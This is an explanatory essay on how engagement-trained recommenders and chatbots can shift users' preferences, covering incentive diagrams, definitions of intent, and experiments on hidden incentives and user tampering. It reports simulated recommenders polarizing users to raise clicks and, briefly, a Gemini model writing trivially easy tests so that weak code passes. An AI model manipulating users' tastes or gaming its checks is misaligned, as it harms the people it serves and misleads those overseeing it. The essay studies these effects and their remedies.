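# Engagement-optimized recommenders and assistants that change what users want without aiming to

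## What it means to shift preferences without an aim, and three tests for manipulation

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. Companies tune many recommenders, and some chatbots, to increase engagement, meaning behaviour they can count, such as clicks, minutes watched, messages sent or return visits. A system tuned this way can change what its users want, even if no engineer sought the change and the software doesn't represent it as a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such influence is manipulation, partly because many accounts of it require a manipulator who acts on purpose.

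Suppose a company trains a video feed only to increase minutes watched, and nothing in the training code refers to users' tastes. A user joins with a taste for comedy and little patience for angry political clips. Some months later, the same user scrolls past the comedy and searches for the angry clips.

### Training on engagement

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes the usual setup for such training, in which researchers model recommendation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a sequence of choices where each choice affects the situation the next one faces. At each step the system reads a state, which is mostly a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations, such as the number of clicks in each category of content over the last hour, six hours and day. The system then takes an action by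 recommending one item or a bundle. The user's response changes the state, and a reward function converts that response into a number, such as a count of clicks or likes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing the next output from what it has observed, to increase the total reward. A discount factor, written γ, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

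An engagement objective is a training or selection target based on user behaviour, such as a reward built from clicks or watch time. Not every live feed uses reinforcement learning, and outsiders can rarely check whether one does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary.

An example shows why the discount factor, γ, matters. Suppose a user finishes a comedy clip with probability 0.5 and an angry clip with probability 0.3, but seeing one angry clip raises the second probability to 0.9 by the next day. If the feed earns one point per finished clip, showing a comedy clip each day for two days earns 0.5 + 0.5γ on average, and showing an angry clip each day earns 0.3 + 0.9γ. Angry clips earn more whenever γ exceeds 0.5. Myopic optimization trains for the immediate reward only,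 so it sets γ to zero and favours comedy. Long-horizon optimization trains for the sum of rewards over many steps, so it favours angry clips, which lose some viewing on the first day but gain more on the second because the user's taste has changed.

Myopic training does not rule out the second plan. Companies also retrain, tune and replace their models based on how they perform over time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this outer loop might push towards whatever long-term strategies most increase profit, even when each model is trained only on short-term measures.

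The example depends on a preference shift, which is a change in what the user wants rather than in what the user does at one moment. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the difference with two students, Alice and Bob. The feed has recommended the same three articles on student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to open the next article, which is about federal politics.

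A user's behaviour can also change while their preference stays the same. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches the preference or is addictive. The recommender can earn the full reward every time either by matching the preference or by always showing addictive content. The preference is fixed in this model, so the addictive policy captures the user's time without changing their taste. In the two-day example, by contrast, the first clip changes the user's taste, and the recommender earns reward from the changed taste later. Researchers use the term auto-induced distributional shift for the wider phenomenon in which a learning system's outputs change its future inputs.

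Click records alone are often not enough to tell these cases apart. The literature also doesn't always distinguish between the relevant terms. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, although a feed could change a person's beliefs about a politician without changing which videos that person enjoys.

### Four axes and three criteria

Carroll and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They consider only influence that the designers did not intend, which excludes cases such as disinformation campaigns, where people use AI to manipulate others.

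On their account, a system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. Incentives depend on the training data and the system's power over people as well as on the objective, since a system that can barely affect its users has little reward to gain from influencing them. Intent concerns whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They include this axis to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from systems that show the same behaviour by chance. They add that describing a system as having intent does not imply that it has a mind, and does not absolve its designers.

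Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On this view, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. What they must be unaware of is less clear. It could be how the system picks items, how engineers trained it, or that any system is operating at all. If not knowing how the system was trained is enough, the influence is covert for nearly every user of a feed, and covertness does little to distinguish one feed from another.

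Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it, so judging harm requires a baseline. The simplest baseline is the person as they were before using the system, but people change for many reasons, and some changes, such as learning something from the news, are for the better. A more careful baseline is the "natural shift", the change that would have happened without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product, or no platform at all, and each would give a different answer. A natural shift may also be towards a more polarised view, so choosing the baseline involves a value judgement.

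These axes suggest three tests for manipulation. The effect criterion is what the influence does to the person. It is based on the harm axis and on the paper's remark that a definition "centered on impacts to humans" would give little weight to where the impacts come from. The incentive criterion is whether changing the person would raise the system's training score. The intent criterion is whether the system acts in order to change the person. Covertness can be added as a condition to any of them.

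Manipulation and a training incentive to influence users can each occur without the other. A system with random, untrained settings could in principle manipulate a user without any training incentive to do so, although this is extremely unlikely. A system that picks the order of maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change its students' beliefs, and would be useless without one. Some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulative, but Carroll and colleagues offer the maths tutor as a counterexample, because a student can ask for exactly this influence. They also explain why dropping intent makes a definition too broad. A learning system must sometimes try actions at random to discover what they do, and one of those trials might covertly harm a user in a way that the objective happens to reward. A definition that counts this single trial as manipulation seems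 too broad, because the system does not keep doing it.

### Incentives as paths through a diagram

The usual tool for finding incentives is the causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Agent Incentives* to analyse machine-learning systems. The diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, structure nodes for features of the world, and utility nodes for the quantities that training increases. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses.

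For the video feed, the decision node is today's clip. The structure nodes include the user's viewing record, their taste today and their taste tomorrow. The utility nodes are the minutes watched today and the minutes watched tomorrow. An arrow runs from the viewing record to the clip, because the feed reads the record before choosing. Another runs from the clip to today's minutes. The company intended this route, in which the feed shows something the user likes and the user watches it. A second route runs from the clip through tomorrow's taste to tomorrow's minutes.

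This second route indicates an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define by asking whether the choice would still affect the reward if it acted only through one particular variable. In the two-day example, with γ set to 1, the angry plan earns 1.2 finished clips on average. If the clips stay the same but tomorrow's taste is held where a comedy clip would have left it, the total falls to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Since the two totals differ and the angry plan is the best one available, the feed has an instrumental control incentive over taste. Myopic training would remove tomorrow's minutes from the reward, so changing taste would no longer affect it.

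Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. A path means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, and the actual numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't measure an incentive's strength, as they acknowledge, so a strong incentive to change users' tastes can look the same as a negligible one.

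Even a strong incentive may have no effect on what a recommender does, because training can stop too early, the data can be too thin, the model can be too small, or the search can settle on a policy that is good but not the best. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the incentive and its effect separately. Tampering with users is "learnable" when a recommender could gain reward by affecting their hidden interests. A recommender "exploits" it when, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect interests. Learnability depends on the training set-up, so it can hold before any training. Testing for exploitation requires comparing two trained policies, one of them from a world that researchers can build in simulation but can hardly ever observe in a live product.

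Designers can try to remove the recommender's incentive to change the user. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that changing the user would bring no gain. They warned that the prediction must concern the user as they were before the feed influenced them, and suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed why that warning matters. Engineers commonly fit such a model to past click data, which already reflects how people changed after seeing recommended content. If people reacted differently to the content, the model would be different, and so would the policy trained against it. The original diagram doesn't show this dependence. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues therefore trust incentive diagrams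 only when no such hidden dependence connects the parts.

A system can also still change users after its incentive to do so is removed. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) use the term "delicate state" for something that is both hard to specify a good value for and easy to influence for the worse; a person's political beliefs might be an example. They propose removing any incentive to control the delicate state, while accepting that the system may still disturb it as a side effect. They count such a system as safe on the assumption that the state is stable enough to withstand undirected influence. The system would meet the incentive criterion, but meeting the effect criterion would require evidence that users' beliefs had held up.

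### Two readings of the intent criterion

On one reading, intent requires a world model, which is an internal account of what actions lead to, and a represented aim, which is a goal the system encodes and uses to choose actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the best-known formal version. It describes an agent by the probabilities it assigns to causal models of the world and by a utility function, which scores outcomes. The agent intends to affect an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been fixed at the value the chosen action would produce. The outcome must also belong to the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, which excludes side effects.

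Suppose that the feed had an accurate model of the two-day user and its only goal was to maximize finished clips. It would choose the angry plan, worth 1.2. But if tomorrow's taste were already fixed at the level the angry plan would produce, showing comedy today and an angry clip tomorrow would earn 0.5 + 0.9, or 1.4, and the feed would have no reason to show the angry clip today. The feed therefore intends to change the user's taste. This verdict depends entirely on the assumed beliefs and utilities, and it can change with the modeller's choice of variables. The paper concedes this in discussing a person who diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it. That person intends only the hit if the model separates "the trolley hits him" from "he dies", but intends the death if the model merges the two.

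Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law and sets four conditions for direct intent:

- Free agency: the system could have acted otherwise.
- Knowledge: it can observe or infer the result.
- Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- Aim: it desires the result, or it had alternatives that it could foresee were less likely to cause the result.

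Carroll and colleagues summarise the last condition as a requirement that the result benefit the system, but the second half of Ashton's wording mentions no benefit. A feed would therefore meet the condition if it foresaw a preference shift and could have avoided it, even if it gained nothing. Ashton defends this by pointing to courts, which cannot observe a defendant's aim and so infer it from the choice. The means to an intended end also count as intended, so a feed that intends the viewing also intends the new taste if that taste is necessary for the viewing.

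The knowledge and foresight conditions are harder for an ordinary feed to meet. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, recommenders usually use the click record as a stand-in for the user's hidden interests rather than trying to estimate them. Many also use "model-free" methods, which learn how much reward tends to follow each action without learning what the action does to the world. Ashton accepts that such methods plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect from earlier choices reflect information about later states, but denies that random exploration can be intentional. It remains open whether this implicit planning includes an estimate that the user's taste will change.

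The law also recognises a weaker form of intent, called oblique intent, which covers side effects that the actor did not seek but knew to be almost certain. The standard example is a person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance, killing the passengers. A companion paper by Ashton, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to the formal framework of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intent leaves out such side effects.

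The other reading concerns behaviour, specifically whether the system would act differently if its actions had different results. Kenton and colleagues use this criterion to define an agent. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Ward and colleagues turn the idea into a test for intent, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to a program that researchers had trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went on to the end, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

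This kind of test needs no access to the system's beliefs, which is a large advantage when nobody can read the software's inner workings. It can also give the wrong result. In one exchange that Ward and colleagues report, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added a sentence claiming to already know the recipe. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user the recipe. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

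The two readings can give opposite verdicts on the same feed. Suppose a company trains it once, with a model-free method and a long horizon, and then freezes the policy. The feed shows angry clips early, which raises its reward later. On the first reading there may be no intent, because the software contains no model of users' tastes and no goal about them. On the second, the verdict depends on whether the system includes the training process or only the frozen policy. If angry clips stopped changing anyone's taste, the frozen policy would keep showing them. Training it again in that world would produce a different policy, since comedy would now earn 1.0 and angry clips 0.6. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent in their sense, while the process that trained it is. Similarly, a thermostat cannot adapt to a heater that cools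 the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater.

Ward and colleagues proved that the belief-based and behaviour-based definitions agree if the system is "robustly optimal", meaning that it finds the best policy under every possible change to its surroundings, and if it switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. Nobody has shown that a commercial feed is close to robustly optimal. Engineers fit it to the users and content they have, so its behaviour under other conditions may reflect the limits of its training more than any goal it has.

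## A simulated news recommender that gains accuracy by changing its users

A feed trained only for immediate reward should gain nothing from changing its users' tastes, because the benefit arrives later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail even if the reward stays the same. When they added an outer loop that compared models during training and copied the better ones, models that would otherwise have been short-sighted began to do worse at first in ways that made their later task easier. The three researchers and Shane Legg had raised the problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

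### Hidden and revealed incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift, the change a system causes in its own inputs, can take two forms in a news service. Covariate shift changes who uses the service. Inflammatory articles, for example, may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Concept shift changes what the same readers respond to. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false story once makes it seem more accurate, which presumably raises interest in similar stories. Only concept shift can be a preference shift, but the two can look alike in aggregate click data. If half the readers like sport and half like politics, the share of clicks on politics will rise whether the sports readers leave or come to prefer politics.

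Such shifts can also be desirable. A collision-warning system is meant to make its own predictions false by prompting drivers to avoid the crash. Problems arise when designers assume that no shift will occur. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known answers, usually treats each example as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. On a live platform, however, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

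The paper distinguishes four terms for incentives:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner would not take up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would take it up under those conditions.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so.

Incentive diagrams help to find which incentives are present. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods reveal those incentives to a learner. A large simulation is poorly suited to testing this, because a learner there may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive. They therefore built two very simple environments in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive. They called these "unit tests", after the software practice of checking one small component at a time.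 A learner passes if it ignores the opportunity to cause a shift.

### Predicting two random numbers

In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of 0, so 0 is the best guess for each. One number, the steady target, always has variance 1. The other, the volatile target, normally has variance σ². But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the steady target, the volatile target is exactly 0 at the next step.

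The average squared error of a prediction is the target's variance plus the square of the prediction's distance from the target's average. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 for the steady target raises the error by 0.25. The prediction must be slightly above 0.5 to have any effect, so the actual increase is slightly larger. It lowers the error at the next step by σ², so it reduces the total error once σ² exceeds 0.25. Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 2 per step. A learner that switches to just over 0.5 has an error of about 2.25 at the first step and about 1.25 at each later step, so its total error is lower after two steps.

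Ordinary gradient descent does not find this strategy. After each step, it moves each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For a prediction *p* of the steady target, the average slope of the error is 2*p*, which pushes *p* back towards 0 wherever it starts. The strategy's benefit appears at the next step, as a smaller error on the volatile target. Gradient descent uses that error to adjust only the volatile target's prediction, so it never connects the benefit to the earlier prediction that produced it.

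The outer loop can make that connection by selection. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method that trains many learners in parallel, copies the weights of strong performers over those of weaker ones, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% after every interval of *T* steps. In this test, it ranks learners by their error on the last step of the interval.

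Random targets keep the predictions moving, so some learners will be above 0.5 by luck. For example, if the loss is the sum of the two squared errors and the learning rate is 0.1, noise alone puts a learner's prediction above 0.5 about 7% of the time in the long run. That is about seven learners in a population of 100, and usually one or none in a population of ten. With σ² at 1, a learner that has stayed above 0.5 has an average error of 1.25 on the last step, compared with 2 for a learner near 0, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. Gradient descent then pulls the copies back towards 0, and the next round is more likely to copy those still above 0.5.

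Learners without the outer loop almost never adopted the strategy, while those in large populations with population-based training often did. Shorter intervals also made failure more common by giving the outer loop more chances to act.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second unit test uses reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and its previous one:

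| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have learned to defect. Defection therefore passes the test, and cooperation represents giving up reward now to improve one's later circumstances.

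Agents without an outer loop defected. With population-based training, a large population and short intervals, many cooperated. They did so even when the outer loop acted after every step, so considering rewards over a longer period could not fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues proposed that a correlation between steps also contributed. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago, and so is probably collecting the benefit. In their example, one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it, but at the next step its own reward falls to −1/2, below the 0 that the remaining cooperators earn.

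Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last *T* steps. The agents then cooperated only when *T* was greater than one, as expected if the longer time horizon caused the cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here estimates the average reward that has followed each action, again with no weight on the future. If the agent's previous choice were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so its estimates come mainly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. The two estimates can end up nearly equal, and cooperation can then persist. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated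 most of the time. This happened only when the researchers started the agent as if it had just cooperated and gave it one artificial memory of defection going badly. Without that start it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise.

### Context swapping

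The proposed remedy, context swapping, places several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If there are more copies than steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to a copy before the next update. A learner that cooperates therefore benefits whichever learner enters that copy next. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so this lowers the cooperating learner's own chance of being copied.

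With context swapping, the results of both unit tests were nearly the same as without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

### The news simulation

The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which affects how often its members visit, and an interest score for every type of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network uses only the user's type to predict which article the user will choose. The simulation draws the top article from those predictions, and the user then clicks on an article according to their interests.

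The top article changes the user type's loyalty and interests. Loyalty changes by 0.03 times the type's interest in the article, so an interest of 0.5 would raise loyalty by 0.015. Interest in the article's topic also rises by 0.003, whatever it was before, and the simulation then rescales the type's interests so that a gain for one topic lowers the others. The loyalty rule represents people's tendency to seek out what they already like, and the interest rule represents the effect of repeated exposure. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that these shifts are built into the simulation. They were testing whether an outer loop makes the shifts faster or larger.

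The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel, starting with identical users, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the recommenders that had predicted clicks most accurately. It adjusted no other settings. Neither the training target nor the selection rule referred to users' interests or to how many articles they read.

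The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their training. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and moved those interests further overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole user base. One likely reason is that copying takes recommendations that suited an already narrowed audience and shows them to other audiences, which then narrow in the same direction.

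A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it learns faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop had caused more shift than the others, but at low accuracy they had caused less. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong performers could exploit the incentive. This comparison only partly separates skill from influence, because narrowing users' interests makes them easier to predict, which raises accuracy. The pattern held only when the user types began at roughly equal size and the loyalty rate was higher than the interest rate.

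Context swapping did not work here. It had no significant effect on the shift when there was an outer loop, and it mainly slowed learning when there wasn't. The copies of the simulation started with the same users but diverged, so the best recommendation for a user type in one copy could be poor in another. A real platform would have the same difficulty from the start, since no two groups of its users are identical.

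### Outer loops and feedback in current systems

Large recommenders now have outer loops that run with little human work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google has deployed on YouTube. Language-model agents propose changes to the ranking model's training method, architecture and reward, then train the candidates and score them on past data. Another agent ranks the candidates every day, tests the best on live traffic and ends unpromising trials. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. One agent searches user logs for signals that predict engagement and rewrites the reward to include them. A reward it built raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for one part of the site by 0.17%. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems.

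The YouTube system has the same two levels as the 2020 experiments, but its outer loop chooses among designs and trains each one. Population-based training instead copies the weights, which gives it more direct control over what a model does. YouTube's ranking model also learns to estimate long-term value, so even without the outer loop, myopia would not keep it from responding to an incentive to change viewers. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction and list survey responses among the possible signals. They do not report whether viewers' preferences changed, so their results cannot show whether the outer loop selected for such a change.

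Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether one-step training hides incentives that span several steps in language models. A version of Google's Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that was graded by those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. When the researchers rewarded each step separately, so that the model earned nothing for writing a test its later code could easily pass, it did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In another experiment, the multi-step strategy returned when the reward for a step depended on what happened afterwards. As in the 2020 unit tests, information about later results had come back through a part of the process other than the discount factor. Neither experiment involved changing anyone's preferences.

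In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked in real conversations for a feedback loop in which models learn views from people and then reinforce them. They used about a year of messages from a website that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured the diversity of the concepts users mentioned related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active users, an analysis that controlled for user identity estimated negative effects on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence early-stage, and other events at the time of the switches could have affected the results. The study also does not show that less diverse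 users improved any model's score, so it is about feedback rather than incentives.

Theorists call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model, deploying it changes the data, and they have to fit it again. Researchers look for models that perform well on the data that result from deploying them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to cases where the data depend on every model deployed so far, with music recommendation as an example. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have a lower error on the data that the sequence produced. Stability does not protect preferences, because a recommender could meet that standard by narrowing its listeners' tastes and then predicting them well.

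### Applying the three criteria

In the news simulation, whether a recommender meets the effect criterion depends heavily on the baseline. Every recommender changes users from how they were at the start, because the simulation's rules guarantee it. The selected recommenders change users more than a recommender trained without the outer loop does at high accuracy, and less at low accuracy. The simulation doesn't measure whether users are better or worse off, so it can show that their preferences shifted but not that the shift harmed them. Krueger and colleagues did not want to prevent every such change. They distinguish removing an incentive to change preferences from creating an incentive to preserve them, because the second could also block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

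The simulation meets the incentive criterion because more predictable users raise the accuracy score. The recommender without the outer loop also meets it, though there the same incentive is hidden. Adding the outer loop can change the behaviour that training produces without changing the incentive, so an audit of the objective alone would miss the difference.

The simulation contains no intent under the belief-based reading of the intent criterion. Each network uses a user's type to make predictions about articles. It receives no record of past interests, does not forecast future ones and has no goal concerning them. The outer loop only compares accuracy scores and copies weights, so it has no representation of users. Selection favours the shift in users' interests even though no network represents that shift as an aim.

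The behaviour-based reading depends on whether the process would produce different recommenders if recommendations had no effect on users. In the unit tests it clearly would, because without the later benefit, selection would favour predicting 0 and defecting. The answer is less certain in the news simulation, because Krueger and colleagues did not test it with unresponsive users. They switched the outer loop on and off but left the users equally responsive in both cases.

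## Simulated feeds that steer users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy

In the news simulation, training ignored later rewards, but an outer loop that selected between models brought them in. Long-horizon training counts later rewards directly, so it can teach a recommender to change its users without that selection. Some platforms now take users' later behaviour into account in training. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method for Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that uses patterns in users' behaviour as a stand-in for long-term engagement. Engagement and retention both rose in a long-running A/B test, which randomly assigned users to different versions of the product.

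### When converting a user pays

Suppose a feed offers two kinds of clip, A and B. A user who likes A clicks A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. Each showing of B has a 0.1 chance of converting the user to B. Converted users are easier to satisfy because they click B with probability 0.9.

A feed that always shows A gets 0.5T clicks on average over T steps. If the feed always shows B, the user has a 0.9^(t−1) chance of still being unconverted at step t, so that step gets 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.9^(t−1) clicks on average. The total over T steps is 0.9T − 7(1 − 0.9^T) clicks on average.

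| Steps (T) | Clicks from always showing A | Clicks from always showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 6.50 | 6.48 |
| 14 | 7.00 | 7.20 |
| 30 | 15.00 | 20.30 |

Converting the user is worthwhile when T is at least 14. If the feed could detect conversion, it could switch back to A for unconverted users near the end, and showing B first would then be worthwhile from T = 9. A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.2 and always shows A, apart from any random trials.

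A long-horizon system can learn the conversion plan by Q-learning, with no description of the user. The method keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, it updates the number for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the situation is a record of how many clips of each kind the user has seen and clicked. Situations with many clicks on B acquire high entries, because more clicks tend to follow. Those entries raise the entries for the situations that lead to them, and eventually the entry for "show B" exceeds the one for "show A" at the first step. The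 table contains only estimates of future clicks, and no entry represents the user's taste or a conversion.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation of this kind around political news. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions or interests as part of a policy that maximizes long-term engagement.

Their recommender offers one post at each of 30 steps, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, with γ set to 0.999. Each simulated user has three hidden click probabilities, one per source:

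| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the resulting probability at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, and they call it a great simplification.

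For the strong left user, a right-wing post gets 0.1 clicks on average, 0.3 fewer than a left-wing post. Raising the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the ceiling would add an average of 0.35 clicks at every later step.

The researchers trained a single Q-table on all five users, drawing one user at random for each run. They chose a table over the neural networks common in industry because tabular Q-learning provably converges to the best policy. A network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward, which would have left their question unanswered.

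The trained policy treated left-wing users in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of a run, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whose interests never change in the simulation, got posts that matched their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four new users whose click probabilities were not in the training set.

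Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparison with a policy trained where posts don't change people, but they did not report training one. The results for the centrist user partly make up for this, since the policy showed no such detour when there was nothing to gain from one. The right-wing posts also came after the phase that identified the user, which makes a harmless explanation less likely.

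A cruder recommender chose posts at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had the best record. It earned similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that policies without deliberate tampering can do about as well, yet training repeatedly converged on one that tampered. The comparison is imperfect because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarized its users somewhat and gained reward from doing so.

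Researchers had already proposed fixes for a related problem called reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the parameters of its own reward function. The parameters have a correct value that the system cannot affect, but the system works from an estimate, which it can corrupt. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender is structured differently. Its reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into points, and nothing corrupts it. The user is part of the environment that determines which clicks follow which posts, and the user's interests have no fixed correct value independent of the system's actions.

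Most of the proposed fixes also assume "uninformativity", which here would mean that the user's hidden interests have no effect on the next state the system observes. But a recommender's state is a record of clicks, which depend on those interests. Removing the clicks would satisfy the assumption, but the system could then no longer learn which recommendations work.

Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones avoids this assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the predictions rely on a model of the original user, which goes out of date. A person may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, and a recommender tied to the old model would keep withholding political posts. Designers using the proposal would have to separate the changes a feed causes from those that would have happened anyway.

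### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to make that separation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x_t. The engagement value of an item is the dot product u_tᵀx_t. In their experiments both vectors lie on a unit circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from 1 for an item that matches the user's taste exactly to −1 for an item on the opposite side of the circle.

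Platforms observe users' choices rather than their preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, and a formula assumed in advance converts it into a prediction of the next choice. Training rewards accurate predictions of choices, so the network has to learn how preferences change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it recommend a list of items, sampled the user's choice from the network's prediction, added both to the record and repeated these steps. A company could use this method to estimate a preference shift before releasing the recommender that would cause it.

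To judge the forecast, the paper defines "safe shifts", a short list of ways for preferences to develop that designers are willing to trust, and flags anything that departs far from them. It does not define good and bad changes. One candidate for a safe shift is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural preference shift", which would ideally be how preferences develop if the user could see all content directly and had full control over the process. No such users exist, so the paper substitutes users who receive random recommendations.

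They measure the distance between the preferences a policy π produces and the safe ones as follows:

D = Σₜ E[(x_t)ᵀu_t − (x_t)ᵀu_t^safe]

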